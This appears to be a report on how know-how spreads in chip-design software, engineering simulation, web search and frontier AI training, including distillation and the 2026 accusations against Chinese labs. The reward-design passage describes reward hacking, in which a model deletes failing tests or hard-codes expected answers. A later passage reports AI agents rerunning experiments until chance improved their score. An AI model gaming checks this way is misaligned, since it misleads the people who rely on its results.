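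Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier of chip-design software, is buying companies to fill gaps in its tools for verifying circuits, placing and wiring them, and simplifying their logic (Li 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). It spent 73% of its revenue on research in one reporting period, but that came to only 365 million yuan, or about $50 million. Synopsys spends about a third of its roughly $7 billion yearly revenue on research.

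In November 2026 Huawei was using a full chain of Chinese design tools on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). This is good evidence that the tools work together, but one project can't show how they compare with American tools on the most advanced chips. In June, analysts cited in Cao (2026), *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, thought that breaking American dominance would be far from easy.

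### Engineering simulation

Engineers use simulation software to predict how a wing will bend or how air will flow through an engine. The equations are in textbooks, and some capable programs are free. NASA released the source code of Nastran, its program for calculating stresses in structures, in the early 1970s. MSC was one of the companies that sold improved versions, and in 1999 it bought its last two Nastran competitors. More than 50 years after NASA released the code, Cadence bought MSC for $3.25 billion, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

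MSC had other products, but customers were also paying for software that had been checked for decades. Engineers compare a program's predictions with wind-tunnel measurements and crash tests, and learn which approximations suit which parts. A new program can solve the equations correctly and still give a wrong answer because someone chose a poor approximation of turbulence. Manufacturers that switch programs would also need to convert and recheck years of old models.

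Synopsys paid $35 billion for the simulation company Ansys, and Siemens bought another, Altair. Both buyers already employed many programmers, so they presumably thought building equivalents would take too long, though they were also buying customers.

Ansys, Siemens and the French company Dassault Systèmes have long dominated the market for simulation software in China. Chinese suppliers such as Suochen sell alternatives, largely to defence companies and research institutes. These customers have test results that could help validate the software, but keep many of them secret. As of 2026, outsiders have little evidence of how accurate the Chinese packages are. Sales figures wouldn't show this, because the government encourages buyers to choose domestic software.

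### Web search

In 1998, Google's founders published the central idea of their search engine, that a page is probably important if other important pages link to it. Competitors could use similar methods, but they could not get Google's users. If many people who type the same words skip the first result and click on the third, Google can move the third one up.

In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and found that it received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. At that ratio, a rare question that people ask Google 90 times a month would reach all its rivals together about ten times. Google owes its share partly to quality, but it also paid Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with competitors,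 among other remedies.

China has had a strong search engine of its own for more than twenty years. Baidu was founded in 2000 and led the Chinese market before Google moved its Chinese service out of the mainland in 2010. Baidu had plenty of Chinese users to learn from, and censorship later shielded it from Google. It did much worse in Japan, where it closed its search service in 2015. By 2026 Baidu's main competition at home came from AI chatbots and search inside apps such as WeChat.

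### When software behaves like software

Companies trying to catch up in chip-design software, simulation software or web search need data from outside their own computers to tell whether their product is good enough. They have to check chip-design software against measurements of manufactured chips, simulation software against wind-tunnel results, and search engines against the clicks of millions of people. The leaders collect more of this data every day.

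Software therefore spreads quickly when a follower can see what the program is supposed to do, can test its own version cheaply and completely, and doesn't need data that only the leader's users or partners produce. Customers must also be legally free to switch without a third party's approval. A government can supply some of these conditions by giving a domestic company a protected market, as happened with Baidu. That works less well if the data the company lacks has to come from foreign foundries.

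AI agents mainly reduce the work of writing the code. Agents like those that rewrote Bun might reproduce much of a chip-design program in weeks, but TSMC would still have to share its measurements and agree to accept the program's results.

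## What training a frontier model requires, written down and not

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called parameters, and the programs that produce it are ordinary software. But rebuilding a model differs from rebuilding Bun because a lab can't test whether its next model will be good before training it. That training can take months on thousands of chips.

Training starts with a huge body of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average prediction error, called the loss. Later stages train the model to carry out tasks.

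| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What open-weight labs usually publish | What they usually keep back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Web pages, papers, code, machine-written text | Trillions of tokens in a chosen mix | Total size, outline of the filters | The text and the exact mix |
| Architecture | Published designs, the limits of the chips | A complete design | Nearly all of it | Most rejected designs |
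| Small experiments | Small models, samples of data | Settings for the large run | A few comparisons | Most results, especially failures |
| Long run | Data, design, settings, thousands of chips | A base model | Main settings, final parameters | Full logs, most saved states |
| Reinforcement learning | Base model, tasks, ways to score them | A model that can finish tasks | Algorithms, outline of the software | Most tasks and scoring guides |
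| Evaluation | Models and tests | Scores, a list of weaknesses | Scores on public tests | Private tests |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their best models, publishing mainly test scores and safety findings. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcaster Shawn Wang said that outsiders knew less and less about the big labs and did not even know the size of GPT-4. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from labs somewhat behind the frontier, and the leaders may have methods that nobody outside has described.

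### Choosing what the model reads

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes the design of the lab's 1.6-trillion-parameter model down to the number of layers (61), but covers the training data, more than 32 trillion tokens, in two paragraphs. DeepSeek removed batches of automatically generated pages and favoured long documents such as scientific papers, but does not give the share of each kind of text.

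Another Chinese company, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), explains some of its filters in *GLM-5* (2026). One is a classifier that picks out useful facts from web pages of low or medium quality. Zhipu trained it on Wikipedia entries and examples labelled by a language model. A competitor could copy the idea but would have to find its own cut-off for what to keep.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026. None came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source, asks for. This is evidence of secrecy rather than tacit knowledge, since a lab must have its data mix written down and could publish it quickly. Labs withhold it partly because of competition and probably also because of lawsuits over copyrighted text.

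Some developers do publish their data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists several families of models released with data and code, including OLMo, which he helped build. He puts Nvidia's Nemotron models in an intermediate category because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their data.

The fullest release came after Mozilla's count, in November 2026, when the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi published six models with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 saved states and the logs of 58 runs. The accompanying report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), also documents the software that prepared the data, which includes about 10 trillion tokens of machine-written text. For the later stages of training, the university released the tools for regenerating the data. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, came first or second on most coding and agent tests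 against four other open-weight models but was weaker on expert-level science.

The release also shows how much judgement the choice of data takes. The university's team ran experiments meant to settle the data mix in advance, but after training the largest model on about 7 trillion tokens, it switched to a mix with a larger share of web text and less source code for the remaining 8 trillion.

### Small experiments and expensive bets

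Architecture is probably the best documented part of training, but a published design can perform worse than expected in a new setting. Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. It combined this with Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters). On a reasoning test, the result scored 48.9, compared with 53.3 for a more conventional design. Zhipu's engineers raised the score to 51.8 by making the optimizer treat separate parts of the attention mechanism independently. DeepSeek's design needed adjusting when something around it changed, as the settings for a cluster of turbine blades do, but Zhipu could describe the adjustment in a few sentences.

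No lab can afford to test every idea at full size. Labs therefore train small models and look for scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the size of a model and its results or best settings. The Abu Dhabi team used one for the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. If the rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model learns too slowly. In the team's experiments, the best rate was roughly proportional to

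1 / √N

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The smallest model in the family uses 0.88 billion and had a learning rate of 0.0008. The largest uses 23.6 billion, about 27 times as many, so the rule gives 0.0008 / √27, or about 0.00015. The team used 0.00014. This doesn't test the rule, because the team relied on it to choose the rate, but it lets a stranger make the same choice in a minute.

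Other choices were less clear. The team first planned to train the largest model on about 67 million tokens before each adjustment to its weights, close to what DeepSeek had used for an earlier model. It tested this plan on three models about a tenth as wide as the final one. Halving the amount of text per adjustment reduced the loss on the training text by 3–5%. On text held back for testing, two of the models improved by only 1.1% and 0.4%, and the third got 0.1% worse. The team still halved the amount for the largest model. Finding out whether that was right would require training that model a second time.

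A small test can also mislead. Zhipu tried to save computing power by restricting half of a model's layers to nearby text. On inputs of 4,000 tokens, the restricted version scored 94.9 and the original 95.2. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, the restricted version scored 6.5 and the original 75.3. Further training raised the restricted version's score only to 44.9. Someone who had tested only the short inputs might have used the restricted design in a much larger model.

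Researchers who have seen many such failures presumably know which results to distrust, and this judgment is the part of AI training that most resembles a craft. But each published failure makes a piece of that experience available to everyone. *GLM-5*, for example, includes the table of scores for the rejected design.

### Keeping a long run going

In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model, on 992 chips. In about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and lowered the learning rate. They also tried a simpler optimizer mid-run, saw progress stall and switched back.

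Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 records 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Software handled almost all the interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. Most of the routine that engineers followed by hand in 2022 had become code. Larger clusters have more failures, so the increase in interruptions does not mean that Meta had become worse at running them.

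The newer reports treat broken hardware as normal and pay more attention to loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. The Abu Dhabi team's software saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, where a step is one adjustment of all the parameters. Every half hour it checks for ten consecutive steps with the loss above 0.97 throughout and above 1.2 at least once. If it finds them, it restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. These thresholds suit only this run, but any engineer can read and change them.

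Restarting the run with the software did not always work. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, the loss spiked there again. The run got past that point after engineers restarted it from step 196,000. Soon afterwards the software restarted the run more than forty times from another checkpoint, until a return to step 200,000 got it moving again.

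The team deliberately set no limit on such repeats, because they alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back. Training the largest model took 40 returns to checkpoints earlier than the latest one. The longest undid 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training. That was a little under 1% of the run, so a wrong guess about how far to go back would lose little progress.

A better method can make this skill unnecessary. The Chinese company Moonshot reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, using a modified version of the Muon optimizer. (Kimi K2 is unrelated to K2-Horizon.) DeepSeek also used Muon and did have spikes, so using that optimizer alone does not prevent them.

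DeepSeek found that going back to a checkpoint helped with the spikes only temporarily. Its model consists largely of small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers and found two remedies. When a spike occurs, its software temporarily switches the router to a slightly older copy of the parameters. It also caps certain values at 10 throughout training.

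DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why these remedies work, just as Intel copied pipe bends between factories without knowing whether they mattered. But another lab can copy the cap with a few lines of code and see fairly soon whether its own spikes stop.

Wang argued in 2024 that the expertise needed to run very large clusters would be hard to steal without stealing the infrastructure too. This argument is less convincing now that the Abu Dhabi team has published the software it used to train its models. The argument may still be true of the largest clusters, whose owners publish little about how they run them.

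### Designing tasks and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the attempt. Training then makes successful behaviour more likely. The task takes place in an environment, such as a search engine, a simulated customer or an isolated computer with files to edit. DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands of these isolated computers at once. Moonshot created 51.2 million of them while training and testing its Kimi K3 model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

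Deciding what to reward is harder than running the computers. Suppose a lab asks a model to repair a program and rewards it for the share of tests that pass. A model that can edit the tests may learn to delete the ones that fail. The lab can forbid that, but it then has to anticipate other tricks, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This kind of cheating is known as reward hacking, and *K2-Horizon* includes an audit for it.

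Many tasks, such as writing a useful report, have no simple test for whether the result is good. Labs used to collect large numbers of human ratings and train a separate model to predict them. DeepSeek now writes scoring guides and has the model it is training grade answers against them. It says this requires only a small number of human ratings. A competitor can copy the published method, but would still have to write good guides and notice when the model was giving high marks to bad work.

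Less obvious mistakes can also distort training, such as restarting an answer from the beginning when a machine stops partway through it. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting the unfinished ones would gradually teach the model to be brief. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token as the model produces it. An engineer might take a long time to discover the problem alone, but can now read about it in one paragraph.

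The order of training also matters. When the Abu Dhabi team applied its mathematics training to a late version of its smallest model, the model's outputs lost almost all their variety, which leaves reinforcement learning few different answers to select from. Alternating mathematics and coding solved the problem. That order was only a starting point for the team's larger models, which needed a different one.

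Labs also need good tests to tell whether any of this is working. In the Abu Dhabi project, tests of the largest model after reinforcement learning showed that it struggled with unfamiliar formats for agent tasks, so the team added a final round of training to correct this. DeepSeek and Zhipu use private tests alongside public ones. A follower that has only public tests may train a model that scores well on them but disappoints its users. Private tests are codified knowledge, but writing a good one requires an idea of what users will want that public tests don't measure.

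### What the other computing power buys

Companies spend most of their development compute on work other than training the models they release, even though competition gives them good reason to use every published result they can. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

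| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share used for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

By these estimates, Zhipu spent about $27 million on final runs and $189 million on everything else. If published papers had contained everything it needed to know, it could have gone almost straight to the final run. The other spending therefore roughly measures what each lab still had to find out for itself, such as which published ideas worked with its own data and chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly concludes that learning from the leaders has not removed the need for experiments.

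It is a rough measure, because the remainder also covers generating synthetic training data and training models the companies never released. Some of the experiments were presumably attempts to get ahead of other labs. The shares for the two Chinese companies also rest on estimates of how much computing each model used. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and would be about 12% without it.

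Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share to final runs because they can skip some of the leader's failed experiments. MiniMax did devote a larger share, but Zhipu's was close to OpenAI's. With three companies and such wide margins of error, the figures can't show how much a follower saves. But they suggest that Zhipu and MiniMax probably couldn't simply follow a recipe.

Moonshot's latest progress also depended partly on knowledge of this kind. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. The abstract lists several changes to the architecture and "refined training and data recipes", but does not separate their effects, so a competitor that copied only the architecture could not expect the whole gain.

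### A training run compared with a wafer run

A training experiment is much easier to study than a wafer. The software can record the loss at every step, save checkpoints of the model along the way and keep the exact order of the data. DeepSeek has also written its low-level programs so that the same calculation gives bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use. Engineers can reload a checkpoint, change one thing and rerun the same stretch of training. They can't do that with a finished wafer, and cutting open a faulty chip to look for the cause destroys it.

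Training experiments also allow cleaner comparisons than fab experiments do. The Abu Dhabi team trained two pairs of models on the same text in the same order, so differences within a pair can't come from the data. In a fab, two wafers always pass through machines in slightly different conditions. A small training experiment may also finish in hours or days, while a wafer takes about three months.

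Training a model isn't manual work, so it involves almost none of what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge, such as a worker's feel for smoothing a casting. Much of the remaining know-how is what he calls relational, meaning that labs could write it down.

Some of the knowledge needed to train a frontier model is harder to record. A log shows that a team halved the amount of text used for each update to the model, but not how much weight each member gave to conflicting results or which ideas they dismissed without a test. The team's sense of which tasks are worth training on also changes as models improve, so a written version would soon be out of date. The largest runs are too expensive to repeat, so even the people who made these choices often can't tell which choices were right.

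Other labs have hardly had time to rebuild the largest K2-Horizon model from the published materials. If an inexperienced team did so for little more than the cost of the final run, its success would be strong evidence that this recipe contains most of what a follower needs. Many failed attempts on suitable chips would suggest that the Abu Dhabi engineers know something that is missing from their logs and code.

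## How training know-how reaches followers

Epoch AI ran a small test of how much a written recipe helps someone who did not write it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In that method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

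Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of it, or 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. The longer report behind Owen and Bye's summary gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, which the summary treats as no improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments until they got a better score by chance.

The results of newer models are more relevant to copying. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had apparently memorised the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 started to build the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's full text.

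Knowing about a method was therefore not enough to make it work. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method despite having good reason to think it was sound, perhaps because it couldn't tell whether the idea or its own version was at fault. The laser builders Collins studied had similar trouble with written instructions, even though they could telephone someone for help. But this evidence covers only one method and a handful of AI agents, and Owen and Bye did not report how human engineers would have done with the same paper and budget.

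### What papers carry, and what people carry

Researchers pick up methods from one another's papers. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) recounts visits to most of the leading Chinese labs in April 2026. Every lab credited DeepSeek's innovations, especially a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which many had built into their own training.

DeepSeek published the training method GRPO in February 2024, and a competent programmer could write a simple version in a day. GRPO has a model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed and each success earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the spread of the scores, then makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely in proportion to the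 results. Earlier methods needed a second model to estimate what score to expect.

Methods also travel in the other direction. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, uses the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot had popularised with Kimi K2 nine months earlier. Chinese researchers told White that they follow American labs through X, formerly Twitter, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. China blocks X, but everyone White spoke to read it daily. Some labs also share code. For example, Alibaba trains its Qwen models using a reinforcement learning program that ByteDance maintains.

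Labs publish selectively, though. According to White, Chinese labs reliably contribute bug fixes to the free software they use, but often keep the features behind their most competitive models in private copies of it. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, gives an older Western example. DeepMind's Gopher model matched two later open models on one test with about a tenth of the compute, and nothing in its paper obviously explained the difference. Better data might explain it, and one test is weak evidence.

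A researcher who changes employer can bring some of the knowledge that papers leave out, such as which small experiments to distrust, and use it from the first day. Epoch AI notes that people move both ways between rich and poor labs, but the rich ones can pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. White thinks this flow has begun to reverse, but bases that on conversations and gives no counts.

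The new employee can't bring the old lab's computers, private tests or colleagues. But AI labs seem to depend less on long experience than chip and engine makers do. The researchers White met averaged about 25 years old. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, written after the same trip, reports that a large share of the core contributors were still students. An engine programme with such a staff is hard to imagine. A capable person can evidently learn to do useful work on these models within a few years, at least with the help of good colleagues and DeepSeek's papers.

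### Knowing that it can be done

Competitors learn from a leader's success that an approach works, even if the leader explains nothing. They can then put more people on the problem and keep going through failures that might have stopped the leader.

In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein-shape prediction contest by a wide margin. DeepMind at first described the design only in outline. A small academic team used the outline to build its own program, RoseTTAFold, and published it in July 2021, on the same day as the full AlphaFold 2 paper. Epoch AI estimated from the published charts that RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones. RoseTTAFold probably used about half as much compute.

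About seven months of work from an outline produced a good imitation of AlphaFold 2. In 2022 another group, OpenFold, trained a version that matched the original's accuracy. OpenFold had the full paper and DeepMind's code for running the model, but not the code for training it. The details missing from the outline evidently mattered for accuracy, but outsiders could use them once DeepMind had published them.

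OpenAI's o1, a more commercial example, was the first well-known "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more time to think, but it hid most of the model's reasoning. Several labs followed within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took a tenth of the compute used for o1, although it calls its o1 figure speculative.

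DeepSeek was probably more than four months behind, because OpenAI must have finished o1 some time before announcing it. DeepSeek was also well prepared, having published GRPO seven months before the announcement. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the main idea in about two weeks. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had nearly everything it needed.

An AI lab that hears of a breakthrough usually has the machines to start trying to reproduce it, even if it has too few of them. According to Interconnects, Chinese labs are particularly well suited to problems that someone elsewhere has shown can be solved. China's EUV project still lacks mirrors like Zeiss's, which may be why the same kind of knowledge has helped it less.

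### Starting from downloaded weights

A follower that downloads an open-weight model immediately has all of the model's capabilities. It can also train the model further, whereas a finished chip can't be developed any further.

In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, from the newsletter AI Proem, people at Chinese labs and technology firms said in early 2026 that the country's labs kept up because DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier and other labs concentrate on the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. One person described an attitude at work that months of experiments could still produce a worse result than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

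They also described a trade in training data. A leading lab might pay a supplier about $10 million for labelled examples, with one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese labs could then allegedly buy part of the same set for $1–2 million. If so, part of a lag of a few months could be the wait for the exclusive period to end.

AI Proem warns that these accounts are unverified, and other evidence fits them poorly. Its sources said that Moonshot and Zhipu had built recent models on DeepSeek's. Both companies have borrowed from DeepSeek's designs, but according to their technical reports, they trained their own base models on trillions of tokens instead of starting from DeepSeek's weights. The labs that Interconnects visited found Chinese data suppliers poor and often built training environments themselves. The account is probably more accurate for smaller labs, or as a description of how much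 everyone learns from DeepSeek.

Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says that some Chinese companies began building such models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many roughly matched the best open-weight models within six months.

A lab that starts from someone else's base model without the training recipe can improve it a good deal, but then has to wait for the next release or learn to train its own base model. AI Proem found people in this position wondering when DeepSeek would release V4.

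### Learning from another model's answers

A follower that can't download a stronger model can still send it questions and train its own model on the answers, which is what most people now mean by distillation. The follower collects problems, sends them to the stronger model and throws out answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards.

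The original technique, from 2015, uses more information. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token by making this sum as small as it can:

−Σ pᵢ × log qᵢ

pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token i, and qᵢ is the student's. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%, the student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Paris. A paying customer usually sees only the word "Canberra". The teacher's probability is then treated as 1 for that word and 0 for all others, and the sum reduces to −log q for "Canberra". This gives the student less information, but it is often enough.

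Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the teacher model gives more detailed feedback. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that gets a sum wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model learns that its answer, 21, is incorrect, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. A teacher can correct each token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, distillation took about a tenth of the processor time of reinforcement learning and worked better. However, Alibaba owned both the teacher and the students, so it could use the teacher's full token probabilities.

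DeepSeek provided the best public demonstration when it released R1. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, which it had prepared with R1. They got no reinforcement learning of their own. Epoch AI compares the results by size:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
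| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about nine-tenths of R1's score on AIME. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached only 47%. The smallest student still did well on the easier mathematics in MATH, but it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing on the science questions. The MATH scores alone would therefore overstate how much distillation transferred.

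Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that distillation probably cuts the compute needed several-fold, but not ten-fold, which is about the gap between the poorer labs and the frontier. Without distillation, a Qwen model would need several times as much compute in its first stage of training to reach the same GPQA score, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same MATH score. The evidence is weaker for a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method.

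Using the answers also takes skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that training on a teacher's outputs has often made the student worse, for reasons researchers had to work out by experiment. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best teacher often isn't the strongest model. He thinks distillation helps most when a lab enters a new subject and needs a first set of good examples. The lab then has to do large-scale reinforcement learning on its own model's attempts, a stage that contributes more to final performance than it used to.

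Chip and jet engine makers face nothing quite like distillation. A competitor can learn little about how a chip or turbine blade was made by examining the finished part. A model's answers, however, are text that competitors can use to train their own models. They can also ask millions of questions, chosen to target what their own models do badly. They still don't learn the data mix or the settings that produced the answers, so distillation spreads the leader's results much better than its methods.

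### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It said the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them through companies that resell access. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The token estimates below assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Interconnects uses.

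| Lab | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Rough number of tokens | What the lab was after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Use of tools and computers, coding, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses, payment patterns and details that matched the public profiles of staff. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip export controls, so it has an interest in how people see their progress, but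 it gave unusually specific details.

Interconnects calls DeepSeek's share negligible, while the other two labs' data could meaningfully improve a model. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the same stage of training. A small amount can still matter, since 4 billion tokens, not much more than DeepSeek's total, turned Qwen models into good reasoners. But those Qwen models started with no such training, and by 2026 DeepSeek had been training its own reasoning models for more than a year.

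In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a much stronger claim. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu to the list. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development and says the Chinese government is probably aware of it.

The public part of the agencies' case has problems with timing. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect.

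More importantly, the agencies count exchanges and tokens but don't measure how much these improved any model. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation gives reasoning a good start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing it would not greatly hamper the labs. MiniMax and Zhipu used only a small share of their compute for final training runs, which supports this somewhat, since a company that mainly copied answers would need fewer experiments. The agencies may have secret evidence that points the other way.

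### What Washington and Beijing have done

White reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026. The bill would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) reported in July that the full House had passed it. It had evidently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass it.

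In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and recommended penalties for illicit extraction and more sharing of information about threats.

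The executive branch has mostly issued warnings. By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese lab on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

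American labs also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its own model, Inkling. Moonshot's licence allowed this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

### How a lab can make copying harder

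Labs can make distillation slower and more expensive. Anthropic looks for unusual patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of accounts, and shares what it finds with other companies. It also checks more carefully who is behind educational and research accounts. The security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful for training. A lab that does this has to be confident in its suspicions, because it might mistake a paying customer for a copier and send them altered answers.

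Hiding a model's reasoning probably does the most to make it harder for followers to train on its outputs. Lambert thinks final answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from the start, and Google stopped showing Gemini's in full. According to Zhou, in October 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could reveal the reasoning.

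These measures leave gaps. Martindale notes that a lab can buy conversations other people have had with a model, and that the model's owner can hardly detect this. Interconnects says distillation is almost impossible to stop entirely while a company sells open access to its model, and predicts that no leading lab will give up that business soon. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that stopping distillation completely would be a temporary setback for Chinese labs. Independent labs would feel it most, because companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

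The other routes differ in how easily a lab can close them. A lab can stop publishing papers and weights at any time, and the American leaders mostly have, though publishing helps a smaller lab recruit and become known. It is harder to keep employees from leaving for a competitor. A Taiwanese court could bar Liang Mong-song from Samsung for a time, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A former employer can still sue over stolen files or trade secrets.

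A lab can't sell a new kind of model without revealing that such a model is possible. It could keep its best models for its own use or a few chosen customers, which Epoch AI lists as one of the limits on distillation. Rivals would then take longer to learn what is possible and to copy it, but the lab would lose much of the revenue that pays for its next model.

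## How long followers lag in AI, chips and engines

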